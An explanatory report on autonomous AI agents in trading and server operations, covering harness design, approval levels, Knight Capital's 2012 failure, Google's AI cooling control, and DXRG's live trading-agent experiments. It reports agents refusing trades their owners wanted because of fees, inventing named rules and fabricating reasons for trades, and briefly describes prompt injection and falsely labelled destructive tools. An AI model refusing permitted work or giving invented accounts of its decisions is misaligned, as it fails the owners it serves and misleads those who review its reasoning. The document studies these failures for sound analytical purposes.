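# Autonomous AI agents in trading, server management and system monitoring: deployments, widening scope and recorded failures

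## What an autonomous agent in a narrow domain is

An autonomous AI agent is a system in which an AI model repeatedly reads the state of its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out through software tools. Such agents now trade shares and cryptocurrencies, restart failing servers and investigate warnings from monitoring software. These domains are narrow because the agent works with a few kinds of data, and usually a short list of possible actions, towards a goal that a person has set. The model is usually a large language model, like those used in chatbots, but an agent can use its output to move money or switch off a machine.

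Willison, a programmer who had long avoided the term "agent", defines it in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025) as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adds that the model decides how to reach the goal without a fixed script. Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, written for FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, describes agents as completing tasks "without human intervention". Taken literally, that would exclude an agent that waits for a person to approve each trade. It seems cleaner to define an agent by the loop and treat its freedom to act as a separate setting.

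Many products called autonomous agents do little on their own. More than 17,000 agents had launched on Virtuals, a cryptocurrency platform, by September 2025, according to *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026). Interviews for that study suggested that most were basic connections to other services and that few could execute trades independently.

### The loop and the harness

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent works, and trading and server agents work in much the same way. A program assembles a prompt containing instructions, a list of available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model then produces either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a specific function. In Bolin's example, the call names the function "shell" and supplies a command that prints a file's contents. The model cannot run the command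 itself, so the surrounding program runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message instead of a tool call. The prompt grows with each round, so on long jobs the program has to replace the older parts with a summary.

Engineers call that surrounding program the harness. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) defines it as the infrastructure that stands between a model's output and any outside action, tracks state between calls, and limits which actions can go through. Liu argues that an agent's model and harness should be tested together. The argument is persuasive because some failures have little to do with the model's ability. A loop can run indefinitely if the harness doesn't cap the number of rounds, and a destructive command will execute if nothing checks permissions.

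Agents now connect to many tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI applications to outside services. A company sets up an MCP server, a program that lists the available functions and the inputs each one needs, and any compatible agent can find and call those functions. Robinhood (2026), a US brokerage, opened customer accounts to outside agents this way in May. Anthropic created the standard and later gave it to a foundation. Downloads of its developer kits have passed 400 million a month, four times the number at the start of the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

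### One turn of a trading agent

An order is an instruction to buy or sell a stated amount of an asset. Traders measure fees and small price changes in basis points, each one hundredth of one per cent. Leverage is the size of a position divided by the trader's own money behind it. A trader who controls $10,000 of an asset with $1,000 has leverage of ten, and loses half of that $1,000 if the price falls 5 per cent. When losses have used up most of the trader's money behind a position, the exchange closes the position by force, which is called liquidation. The exchange does not reopen the position if the price later recovers. Much leveraged cryptocurrency trading uses perpetual futures, contracts that follow an asset's price and never expire. Regular payments between traders betting on a rise and traders betting on a fall keep the contract's price close to the asset's.

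Barton, Constantakis and colleagues document a simpler case in unusual detail in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026). In their 21-day event, DX Terminal Pro, 3,505 agents traded 12 tokens with cryptocurrency that users had deposited.

Roughly every five minutes, the harness gathers the latest prices and trading volumes, the agent's holdings and gains or losses, its recent decisions, and the owner's instructions. The owner gives these instructions through written strategies and five sliders that control settings such as risk and trade size. The model must answer with exactly one tool call, which can buy, sell, or record an observation without trading. Ordinary code then checks that the token is on the permitted list, that the balance covers the order, and that slippage (the gap between the expected and actual price) stays within a limit. The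 system submits a trade to the blockchain, where settlement is irreversible, only if it passes every check. The next prompt includes the new balance.

The trade-size slider and the maximum trade size look alike to a user, but only the maximum is enforced in code. An order above it cannot settle, whatever the model produces. The slider only adds text to the prompt, and the model can misread or underweight that text. The agent has access to swap tokens, but not to withdraw funds or change the owner's settings.

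### One turn of a server agent

Operations engineers call the live system that customers use production, to distinguish it from test copies. Monitoring software raises an alert when a measurement, such as the share of failed requests, crosses a threshold. An incident is an unplanned fault in a live service that needs a response. The first job is mitigation, which means stopping the harm, whether or not anyone knows the cause. Root cause analysis, which means working out which fault produced the symptoms, can wait. A common mitigation is a rollback to an earlier version of the software or its settings. The blast radius of an action is the most damage it can do, if wrong, before something stops it. Deleting a shared database has a far larger blast radius than restarting one server out of a thousand.

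*How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) describes a simulated outage at Google. SREs are site reliability engineers, who keep large online services running. When an alert reaches the engineer on call, the agent fetches the details, searches the logs and compares measurements over time. It then chooses from a fixed set of standard mitigations and proposes restarting the failing job. The engineer reads the plan and approves it.

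The restart fails. The agent reads the error and finds that this job is the only unhealthy one in its group of machines, which suggests a problem with the job's own software or settings. The engineer points it to the relevant source code, and in under two minutes it finds a logic error in a recent configuration change. It drafts a correction, which a person has to review before it goes live. Google was demonstrating its own product, so this example isn't evidence of how often such agents succeed. It does illustrate the loop, since the failed restart was an observation that changed what the agent did next.

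### How agents differ from fixed rules

Automation in both fields is much older than language models. A stop-loss order sells an asset when its price falls below a set level, and a simple script can restart a server whenever its memory fills up. In each case a person chose the trigger and the response in advance. Microsoft contrasts this kind of automation with its Azure SRE Agent, which looks after systems in the company's cloud. According to the agent's documentation, fixed automation repeats the same action regardless of context, while the agent might respond to the same symptom with a restart one day and extra capacity the next.

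Liu uses the term "workflow" for systems between these two, in which a developer fixes the sequence of steps and the model carries out some of them, such as sorting alerts into categories. Many live systems combine a fixed outer sequence with a freer agent inside it.

An engineer can read a short script and work out most of what it will ever do, but can't do this with a model that chooses its own steps. More of the safety therefore has to come from limits on the actions available to the model. Those limits vary a great deal, even among agents with narrow jobs. The DX agents had three possible actions, while Microsoft's agent can run any command in Azure's command-line tool, including commands that create or modify resources.

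### Three kinds of authority

An agent may be limited to reading data, may propose an action and wait for approval, or may act without approval. Azure SRE Agent offers all three as settings, named ReadOnly, Review and Autonomous. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes a finer scale of autonomy at Google. An agent can also have different authority for different actions. Anthropic's products, for example, let a user allow Claude to read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation. DX Terminal Pro had no approval step, since owners could set a strategy or pause the agent but could not choose individual trades.

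Read-only access is the safest of these, but a wrong diagnosis can still send an engineer after the wrong fault. The text an agent reads may also contain a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has hidden there for the model to obey. This becomes dangerous when the agent can also see private data and send it out.

Anthropic reports that people sometimes stop paying attention to repeated approval requests, and it now offers a mode in which the user approves a whole plan at once. Someone also has to decide which actions require approval. In MCP, the author of a tool can label it as read-only or destructive, and the user's software may skip the confirmation for a read-only tool. According to a March post from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project, these labels are only hints, many servers omit them, and an untrustworthy server can label a tool that deletes files as read-only.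 The July version of the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but leaves the design of that step to each application.

### Five dimensions of scope

An agent's scope includes its authority, what it can access, how long it runs, how many copies run, and how far its actions can be undone. Each of these five has widened in at least one recent system.

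- What it can touch: Azure SRE Agent began with Microsoft's own cloud, and Microsoft now lets it connect to Amazon's and Google's as well. Google connections start with read access.

- What it may do without approval: in 2025, Microsoft told users that any action the agent took on their behalf needed their approval. Microsoft now suggests watching its proposals for two to four weeks and then switching the kinds that users consistently approve to Autonomous. That is sensible advice but a fairly weak test. Thirty good proposals in a row are still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true error rate of about 9.5 per cent.

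- How long it runs: Barton and colleagues contrast their agents with those in short benchmark tests. The continuously active ones went through more than 6,000 cycles in 21 days. Over such a stretch an agent that invents a false trading rule can find it again in its own memory and keep paying fees because of it.

- How many copies run: a well-known 2023 simulation of a small town used 25 agents, against the 3,505 that traded real money in DX Terminal Pro. Copies of one model that read the same prices may all make the same mistake at once.

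- How far its actions can be undone: the same research group had earlier run a market with play money, where a bad trade cost nothing. In the live event a bad trade was permanent.

The effects of these dimensions compound. The DX system called its model 7.5 million times, so even one mistake per 10,000 calls would have meant 750 mistakes.

### Why trading and servers came early

Trading and server management suited AI agents before such agents existed, for several reasons that few office jobs share in full. Software could already read prices, balances, error rates and logs. Exchanges and cloud companies already accepted instructions from programs, so developers had little to build before a model could act. Feedback also arrives within minutes, and agents have a number to improve, which is profit in trading and the time it takes to stop an outage in server management.

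The numbers are less informative than they look, though, because profit is very noisy. A good strategy might beat cash by an average of one standard deviation of its yearly returns. If those returns are independent over time, the expected gain over cash takes four years to reach two standard errors above zero, a common threshold for ruling out luck. After 21 days, it is about 0.24 standard errors above zero. Testing on past data gives longer records, but Barton and colleagues point to research showing that such tests mislead when people try many strategies and keep the best, or ignore costs and the effect of their own trades on prices.

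A cleared alert is also weak evidence that a fault has been fixed. One of Google's agents waits for a set period after acting and ends its work if the alert has gone. But an alert can clear because traffic happened to fall, or because a restart emptied a memory that will fill up again. Some faults never raise an alert. Papapanagiotou and colleagues note that conventional monitoring mostly catches failures that engineers already know about, and Google now runs a separate system that searches customer complaints for outages its measurements missed. When Google evaluates its agents, it uses a stricter test than a cleared alert and requires the proposed fix to match the reference answer exactly, down to the software version.

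## Two systems before language models: Knight Capital's order router and Google's cooling controller

Knight Capital's order router followed fixed rules and contained no AI. It cost the firm more than $460 million in one morning. Google's cooling controller used neural networks to choose its own actions, so it was an agent in the full sense, though it worked with sensor readings instead of text. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported that the controller cut the energy used for cooling by about 30 per cent.

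### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight was a US brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its router, SMARS, split customers' orders, known as parent orders, into smaller child orders and sent these to exchanges and other trading venues. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, later investigated the router's failure. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, the trouble began nine years before the failure.

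In 2003 Knight stopped using a SMARS feature called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. A counter added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped Power Peg from sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to an earlier point in the program without retesting Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would keep sending child orders indefinitely if anything switched it on.

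In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Its engineers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the old switch, a flag attached to an order. A server with the new code would handle a flagged order under the new programme, but one with the old code would start Power Peg. The engineers installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring it.

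When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth started Power Peg and sent child orders continuously for each flagged order it received. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not notify SMARS. In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders from customers led to 4 million executed trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. The trades averaged roughly 1,500 a second and nearly 19,000 per parent order.

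Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies that it had not meant to buy. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own, in 74 other companies, and would have to buy them back. These positions eventually cost it more than $460 million, or about $10.2 million for each minute that the router ran out of control. Other traders were affected too, because the price of 37 of the stocks moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight's trades made up over half of the volume.

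### Missed warnings and a repair that spread the fault

Starting at 8:01 a.m., almost 90 minutes before the market opened, flagged orders for early trading caused an internal system to send 97 e-mails that referred to SMARS and included the error "Power Peg disabled". These e-mails were the earliest warning, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

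Once trading began, the unwanted shares piled up in an internal account with a position limit of $2 million. Growing at an even pace, the positions would have passed that limit within the first second. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. Senior staff saw the positions growing at the opening, on a monitoring tool that relied entirely on people watching it. The tool did not display the limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

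Knight had safeguards elsewhere. Its systems checked customers' orders before they reached SMARS, and some strategies in one of its trading groups shut down automatically if their losses passed a limit. The firm could evidently build an automatic stop, but it had not put one on the router.

Technology staff then searched for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This rollback made the problem worse because the previous version contained the fault, and new orders now started Power Peg on those servers as well. Disconnecting the router from the market would have stopped the orders, but Knight had given its staff no clear guidance on when to do that.

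The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the event. That seems right, though a limit on the orders the router could send would have been better protection, since it would also have contained unforeseen faults. Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise. Knight changed that system but did not check whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

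Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The rule dates from November 2010, six months after the "flash crash" in US shares, and requires brokers to control the risks of their connections to exchanges.

### Google's cooling: from recommendations to control

Google's cooling controller began by recommending settings. A data centre's pumps, chillers and cooling towers affect one another, and the best settings change with the weather and the load. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks trained on past readings from thousands of sensors. One set of networks predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), a building's total energy use divided by the energy used by its computing equipment. Two further sets predicted temperature and pressure over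 the next hour, so that the system could avoid recommending settings likely to take the building outside its limits.

DeepMind tested the recommendations in a live data centre by turning them on and off. It reported 40 per cent less energy for cooling and a 15 per cent cut in total overhead. The saving in total electricity is much smaller. In a building with a PUE of 1.12, for example, cutting the overhead by 15 per cent would lower the PUE to about 1.10 and save 1.6 per cent of the electricity. Evans and Gao illustrate the result with one "typical day" of testing, and they give the cooling saving both as 40 per cent and as "up to" 40 per cent. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that researchers later criticised the claim for its lack of peer review and reproducibility.

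At that stage, operators vetted each recommendation and carried it out themselves. They learned from the recommendations, for instance, that spreading the cooling load over more equipment could save energy. But according to Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, they also found that applying the advice took too much effort and supervision, and the operators themselves asked whether they could get the savings without the manual work.

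The version that Gamble and Gao describe controls the cooling directly. Every five minutes it sends a snapshot of the sensor readings to neural networks in Google's cloud, which predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. The system discards any option in which it has low confidence, checks the rest against the operators' safety limits, and picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use. It then sends the instructions to the data centre, where the local control system checks them against its own limits before applying them.

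If the AI breaks a safety limit, the system automatically moves to a neutral state, handing over control gradually to avoid sudden changes in the equipment. Operators can also take over at any time, which returns the plant to the rules that ran it before the AI. DeepMind at first limited the AI to a narrower range of settings than the equipment allowed, giving up some savings for safety, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

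*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a closely related system in more detail. The system used reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns from the results of its own actions. DeepMind, Google and Trane Technologies, a supplier of building controls, tried it on a university campus and in a mixed-use commercial building. At each step, the system sampled 100,000 permitted combinations of settings, predicted their results, removed those likely to break a limit, and usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use. Sometimes it chose one whose results were less certain, to learn more.

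Learning from old records was harder than it looks because the ordinary controller had nearly always done the same thing in the same conditions, so the records contained few examples of anything else. A network trained on them could predict energy use well while ignoring the proposed settings, which made it useless for choosing between settings. The team had to write specific tests to catch this problem.

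### How much energy it saves, and who uses it

In Google's data centres, the reported improvement rose from 12 per cent when direct control began to about 30 per cent nine months later. DeepMind measured this against the sites' own performance before AI control, so other changes at the sites could account for part of it. The figure refers to energy per unit of cooling, so it is not directly comparable with the 40 per cent figure from 2016.

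Luo and colleagues ran a fairer test. At each site, they alternated daily between the AI and Trane's rule-based controller for three months, then compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The AI used 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other than the rule-based controller, which engineers had tuned beforehand. These results are better evidence of what the method itself adds, though they don't refute the 30 per cent figure because these were different kinds of building.

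*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites later savings of 14 to 21 per cent from a learned controller in a working data centre in 2025. The Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) describes the 2016 result as still the industry's best-known benchmark, but cautions that published savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to savings at other sites.

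*Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that only 31 per cent of operators would let a suitably trained AI system adjust equipment settings, such as those for cooling, within fixed ranges, down from 35 per cent a year earlier. But 71 per cent would trust one to analyse sensor data or rank alarms. These figures measure what operators would allow, and actual use could be lower.

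Google's data centres had an average PUE of 1.09 in 2025, against an industry average of 1.54, according to its *Driving sustainable innovation for society*. Google does not mention AI control of cooling there, so it is unclear how many of its sites rely on AI control or how much of the difference this explains.

### Limits, detection and stopping

Knight placed most of its checks before the router, so nothing examined the orders that came out. In Google's design, the local control system checks the AI's instructions and can catch a bad one whatever its cause. That check is only as good as its list of limits, however, and the list is difficult to write. Luo and colleagues needed 59 limits on the settings and 24 on the resulting conditions. Building managers could easily recognise unacceptable situations but struggled to list them all in advance. Some combinations of limits left the AI with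 no permitted action, and some limits were so tight that the ordinary controller broke them too. Code can guarantee that a setting, such as the target water temperature, stays within its limit, but it can't guarantee this for the resulting conditions, which have to be predicted.

Knight's staff noticed a problem almost at once, then spent the rest of the failure looking for its cause. Even if they had stopped the router within one minute, almost 90,000 trades would have gone through at the average rate. Google's controller acts much more slowly and would have issued about nine sets of instructions during Knight's entire failure. Its fallback is automatic, but Gamble and Gao do not report how quickly it takes effect.

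Cooling is also easier to stop safely. The old rules can take over the plant, which then uses some extra electricity. Vigilent, which has sold AI cooling control since 2008, says its product has never caused an outage and credits fail-safes that restore full cooling (Smolaks, 2025, *Lack of trust will hinder adoption of AI-based controls*). The Trane experiments switched between AI and ordinary control daily, dozens of times in all. A trading firm has no state quite as harmless to return to. If Knight had disconnected SMARS after five minutes, it would still have held hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of unwanted shares.

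These two cases do not show that learned controllers are safer than fixed rules. The SEC was investigating whether Knight had broken a rule about controls, so its order focuses on the missing controls. DeepMind chose to publish a success, and the public might never have learned of a cooling fault that ended in a quiet return to the old rules. Donnellan and colleagues found that the few operators with experience of AI built for data centres are reluctant to share their results because they fear losing a competitive advantage.

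Neither case yields a failure rate. SMARS handled about one per cent of all trading in listed US shares, but the SEC's order does not give the number of days SMARS ran without trouble. Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms but do not report how often any of them was triggered.

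## DX Terminal Pro: 3,505 agents trading real cryptocurrency for 21 days

DX Terminal Pro has published failure rates, unlike Knight's router and Google's cooling controller, but the group that built the system also counted the failures. The DX Research Group (DXRG), which makes experimental financial systems on blockchains, ran the event from 26 February to 18 March 2026. Barton and colleagues at DXRG described the design and testing in April. In September, *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) added financial results for the event and for a later fleet of agents trading leveraged contracts.

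Participants deposited ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, in accounts called vaults, and one agent traded from each vault. DXRG (2026) said in a press release the day after launch that over 1,500 people had deposited more than $6.1 million. The agents traded twelve memecoins, which are tokens with no business behind them whose price depends on their popularity. They traded with automated pools of ether and tokens, where buying a token raises its price and selling it lowers the price. Every swap cost 2.3 per cent in fees.

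The event also eliminated tokens. DXRG (2026) announced that, starting on the seventh day, it would periodically remove the token with the lowest market value and spend the ether in the removed token's pool on the leading token. Holders of the removed token would receive compensation in the leading token. After three weeks a single token would remain, and the public could then trade it.

Owners could not place or reverse trades themselves, but they could change their agent's instructions, pause it, withdraw its unspent ether or trigger an emergency sale of its holdings. All the agents used the same model, Qwen3-235B, and DXRG left the model, the prompt template and the checks unchanged throughout. Differences between agents came mainly from their owners' instructions and from what each agent had already bought.

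### From an owner's instruction to a settled trade

An owner might set the Trading Activity slider to 4 out of 5 and the Trade Size slider to 5, cap each trade at 25 per cent of the available ether, and write a high-priority strategy to sell half of any token that has gained 40 per cent. The system stores these choices publicly on the blockchain and reads the latest version before every decision.

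The harness then builds the prompt from a template. It inserts the strategy under a heading described in the prompt as the only binding source of strategies, and adds guidance to match the sliders. An activity setting of 4, for example, adds an instruction not to repeat a recent trade without new evidence. The model is asked to sort each high-priority instruction into one of four types: act now, act when a condition is met, avoid something, or keep holding. The owner's instruction is the second type, so the agent should trade according to its sliders and keep watching until a token has gained 40 per cent.

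Once a token has gained more than 40 per cent, the gain appears in the prompt's list of holdings. The model should then call the sell function, giving the token, the amount and a reason of one or two lines. Code outside the model checks the call, and a program that has permission to swap tokens but not withdraw them submits the trade. The system keeps the prompt, the model's reasoning, the tool call, the result of the checks and the outcome in one record. The team can use that record to tell whether the model misunderstood an instruction, the instruction was contradictory, or the checks rightly refused an order.

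Although the Trade Size slider is only advice, agents followed it closely. In the live event, agents with the slider at 5 spent about 95 per cent of their available ether on a purchase, and agents with it at 1 spent about 2 per cent. This owner's 25 per cent cap would block a 95 per cent purchase. A high-priority strategy can override the sliders, but not the cap, the owner's slippage tolerance or the list of permitted tokens. However, owners choose their own cap and slippage tolerance, and the system accepted values as high as 100 per cent for the cap and 50 per cent for the tolerance, which together prevent very little.

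The prompt also contained instructions to wait about 40 minutes before buying back a token the agent had just sold, and never to sell merely to raise cash. Barton and colleagues do not list these rules among the checks in code, so they presumably limited agents only to the extent that the model followed them.

Advice did influence the agents on average. Those at the lowest activity setting traded on 2.8 per cent of their turns, and those at the highest on 16.8 per cent. Written strategies could still work against the slider setting. Barton and colleagues found that, at the lowest setting, agents with insistent strategy text traded on 3.95 per cent of turns, compared with 1.51 per cent for those without it.

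### Failures found in testing

The team went through 24 versions of the prompt in about three weeks before launch. It ran trials with around 2,000 agents at a time. To compare prompts directly, it also replayed 3,000 saved situations with the same market data and settings. To find out why agents acted as they did, it had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, label 4,900 samples of their written reasoning.

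Many agents followed rules they had made up, citing ones such as "Rule A" or "Hierarchy rule #2" in their reasoning for 57 per cent of sell decisions. The prompt contained legalistic wording and listed the agent's earlier decisions, which the model treated as precedents. After the team removed that wording, explained that past decisions were only context, and told the model not to invent thresholds or named rules, the share fell to 3 per cent. The team also kept the agents' memory short and structured, because retrieving older text often led to more invention once prices and instructions had changed.

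The position of a sentence mattered a great deal. In one version, "Every trade costs 2.3% in fees" was in the eighth paragraph, and 3 per cent of the reasoning samples mentioned fees. In the next version, the team moved the sentence to the first paragraph, and the share rose to 74 per cent. That version also added numerical guidance on how often to trade, so the test did not fully isolate the effect of position, but it is hard to see why that guidance would make agents mention fees.

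The sentence about the fee was true and relevant, but agents that read it before reading about the market often declined to trade, and fees were the main reason in 32.5 per cent of decisions not to trade. That share fell below 10 per cent after the team moved the fee next to a description of typical daily price moves, which were 10 to 50 per cent. The general advice on pacing also came before the exception for high-priority strategies, and it still accounted for 68.6 per cent of decisions not to trade, so the team put the exception first.

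Agents made a different kind of misreading when the system eliminated a token called DOGPANTS in a test. Its price crashed, although holders were due compensation and could do better by waiting. Agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours. The prompt had described the crash first, and the agents took it as proof that their investment had failed. After the team rewrote the passage to explain the payout first, the share of ether that agents invested rose from 42.9 to 78.0 per cent in the affected test group. Barton and colleagues stress that they gave agents the facts and let them decide, but the final wording warned that selling early could forfeit compensation and add fees, which comes close to a recommendation.

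The agents treated loose numerical guidance as rules. The team had suggested, for each activity setting, a minimum share of turns on which an agent should do nothing. The model treated these minimums as targets, and agents at the most active setting traded on 8.3 per cent of turns, less than the 10.7 per cent at the middle setting. Some agents also took "allocate up to 33%" as a target and kept trading to get back to it. When the team replaced the minimums with comparative language, agents at more active settings traded more often, as intended. Agents also traded at regular intervals, explaining that their last trade was six turns ago, until the team told them that the five-minute interval was not a signal.

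Trade counts are stronger evidence than the labels, because an agent's stated reason may not be its real one. In a separate test of 18,560 model calls, the same laboratory swapped the names of tokens while keeping the market data. The models picked tokens named after animals more often, even when their explanations cited market data. The drop from 57 to 3 per cent therefore shows that agents largely stopped citing invented rules in the tests, but their behaviour may not have changed as much.

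### Invented reasons in the live event

The agents continued to fabricate when trading with real money. Barton and colleagues found fabrications in 13.3 per cent of live trades at first and 6.1 per cent by the end of the three weeks. Among decisions not to trade, the share stayed between 41 and 54 per cent. The 3 per cent in testing referred only to sales, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the tests probably made the problem look closer to solved than it was. At these rates, about 18,000 to 40,000 of the roughly 300,000 trades involved a fabrication.

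The prompt was frozen, so a better prompt can't explain the decline. Owners may have written clearer strategies, or the agents that fabricated most may have stopped trading. An agent that invents a reason to do nothing pays no fee, but it can still fail to do what its owner asked.

### What happened to the money

The median account finished with 0.492 times its stake, and 16.2 per cent of accounts made a profit. An agent that refused every trade would have kept all its ether and outperformed about five in six of the others. DXRG reasonably treated refusals over fees as a failure because they stopped agents from following owners who wanted to trade, but the fix was not shown to improve returns.

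Fees can cause large losses even when an agent makes no bad forecasts. If prices never move and an agent puts its whole stake through every swap, it has 97.7 per cent left after one swap and 95.5 per cent after a round trip of buying and selling. After fifteen round trips, or thirty swaps, it has 0.977³⁰, or about 50 per cent. Thirty swaps in 21 days is about 1.4 a day, and an agent could act about every five minutes.

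That result is close to the median return but doesn't explain it. Total trading volume was about $20 million, a little over three times the $6.1 million deposited by the day after launch. That is fewer than two round trips per dollar deposited, and fees came to at most about 8 per cent of deposits. Some small accounts may have traded far more heavily for their size. For most accounts, falling prices and poor timing probably cost more than fees did.

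The overall result also looks much better than the median. Owners deposited 4,984 ether and withdrew 4,589, or 92 per cent. The gap could arise if larger accounts lost less, if some owners withdrew money their agents had never spent, or if a minority won much of what the others lost. Barton and colleagues do not say how much each contributed.

The median alone does not establish that Qwen3 is a bad trader. Only the agents could trade, so during the event one account's profit came largely from the losses of others, and fees came out of every swap. Using a better model in every account would not have changed that. A fairer test would have included human traders, or agents choosing at random, in the same market, but DX Terminal Pro had neither.

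Owners who gave specific instructions, by naming exit conditions or changing particular settings, made a profit 4.2 times as often as those who asked the agent to outperform or pick winners, according to Barton and colleagues. Of the 87 owners who used the sliders and strategy forms but never the chat, about 36 (41 per cent) finished in profit. All 87 chose to work this way, so they may have been more careful traders. Accounts whose strategies were mostly in Chinese also did better than those in English. Qwen3 may understand Chinese instructions better, but these owners also differed in how active and how specific they were.

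### Herding

On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the token FEET within one hour, with 441 purchases in the busiest minute. The agents could not communicate with one another, but they read the same market data, and each purchase raised the volume and price momentum that the next agents saw. Selling could spread the same way. In the largest sell-off, agents made 438 sales of POOPCOIN, with a median gap of 9.5 seconds between one agent and the next.

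The FEET episode is the clearest evidence of herding, because 45 per cent of the active accounts chose the same token out of a dozen in so short a time. Barton and colleagues suggest that the shared model, prompt and data amplified the kind of rush common in speculative markets, but they did not test these causes separately, so it is hard to say how much of the herding came from using one model. Running the same market with several different models would help show this.

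Other measures of herding are weaker than they appear. Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten accounts sold the same token within ten minutes. The 300,000 trades over 21 days average about 100 every ten minutes, or at least eight per token. If about half of those were sales, an ordinary busy spell could easily reach the ten-account threshold.

Portfolios also grew more alike. The average overlap between two accounts, measured as the number of tokens both held divided by the number at least one held, rose from 0.304 to 0.473. Some increase was inevitable because the event kept removing tokens and compensating their holders with the leading one. If every account held four tokens at random, for instance, the average overlap would rise from 0.22 with twelve tokens available to 0.52 with six. The observed increase could therefore have happened without agents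 imitating each other more.

Barton and colleagues also report evidence that the agents disagreed. They found that 92.9 per cent of trades took place in five-minute periods when agents were both buying and selling the token in question. This figure can overstate disagreement, because a single sale among hundreds of purchases is enough for a period to count. Agents running the same model could make opposite decisions because their owners had different settings and holdings.

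### What the 99.9 per cent settlement rate leaves out

Barton and colleagues report that 99.9 per cent of valid trades settled successfully. A trade counted as valid only after the harness had parsed the model's output, the order had passed every check, and the system had submitted it to the blockchain. The rate excludes malformed and rejected orders, so it could still have been 99.9 per cent if the checks had rejected a quarter of the model's orders.

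The rate also doesn't measure whether a trade was sensible or followed the owner's instructions. When an agent sold a token because of an invented rule, the sale counted as a success if it went through. The figure supports the narrower claim that the software for submitting approved trades worked reliably, but it comes from DXRG's internal count, as Barton and colleagues acknowledge.

DXRG built the system, chose what to count as a failure, and reported how much its own fixes reduced them. The abstract of its April paper gave the settlement rate and the fall in invented rules, but DXRG didn't publish the median return and the live fabrication rates until September. Publishing them counts in its favour, since neither makes the product look good. Outsiders can check the trades and account balances on the public blockchain, but the fabrication rates are harder to check because they depend on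 how DXRG labelled its agents' reasoning.

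## A fleet of leveraged trading agents compared with human traders

Unlike DX Terminal Pro, DXRG's next system, DXAP, let agents trade with leverage and allowed them to be compared with human traders. Between 8 June and 15 August 2026, its users created agents that traded about 100 perpetual futures at live prices from Hyperliquid, the largest decentralised exchange for such contracts. *Public Trader Identity* (2026) puts average daily trading there at $6.6 billion in July. Every trade on Hyperliquid is public, so Barton and colleagues could compare their agents with other accounts over the same days.

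An owner sets the same five sliders as in DX Terminal Pro and can write a strategy. The agent runs on a schedule, ranging from every 15 minutes to every four hours, or when a condition it set earlier is met. Each turn, it reads a summary of the market and its account, calls some of its ten tools, and must end with a final call. Users had created 500 to 599 agents, of which about 100 were active at any time. The agents took 231,638 turns and made 14,596 trades, or about one trade every 16 turns.

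Most of this was paper trading, which is simulated trading at live prices. Each paper account started with $10,000. Six of 19 users also traded real money, in positions of $14 to $2,000. Barton and colleagues analyse the paper and real trades as one fleet, so their results don't show whether agents did better or worse with real money.

No user was in profit on 12 July. By 26 July, the fleet's closed trades had lost $217,000, assuming a uniform fee of 5.5 basis points on each purchase or sale. Without fees, they would still have lost $148,000.

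### Agents and retail traders

Barton and colleagues compared the fleet with a sample of retail traders (individuals with fairly small accounts) over the days up to 15 August.

| Measure | DXAP agents | Hyperliquid retail traders |
|---|---|---|
| Round trips that made money (four days) | 41% of 353 | 50% of 16,009 |
| Median return per round trip (four days) | −0.094% | +0.002% |
| Median holding time (four days) | 2.05 hours | 2.18 hours |
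| Accounts ahead over the week | 15% of 117 | 53% of 4,828 |
| New positions betting on a rise | about 78% | about 60% |

The nine-point gap in winning round trips could easily be chance. Positions opened on the same day tend to win or lose together, and Barton and colleagues estimate that ignoring this makes margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow. With that correction, the gap is about 1.4 standard errors.

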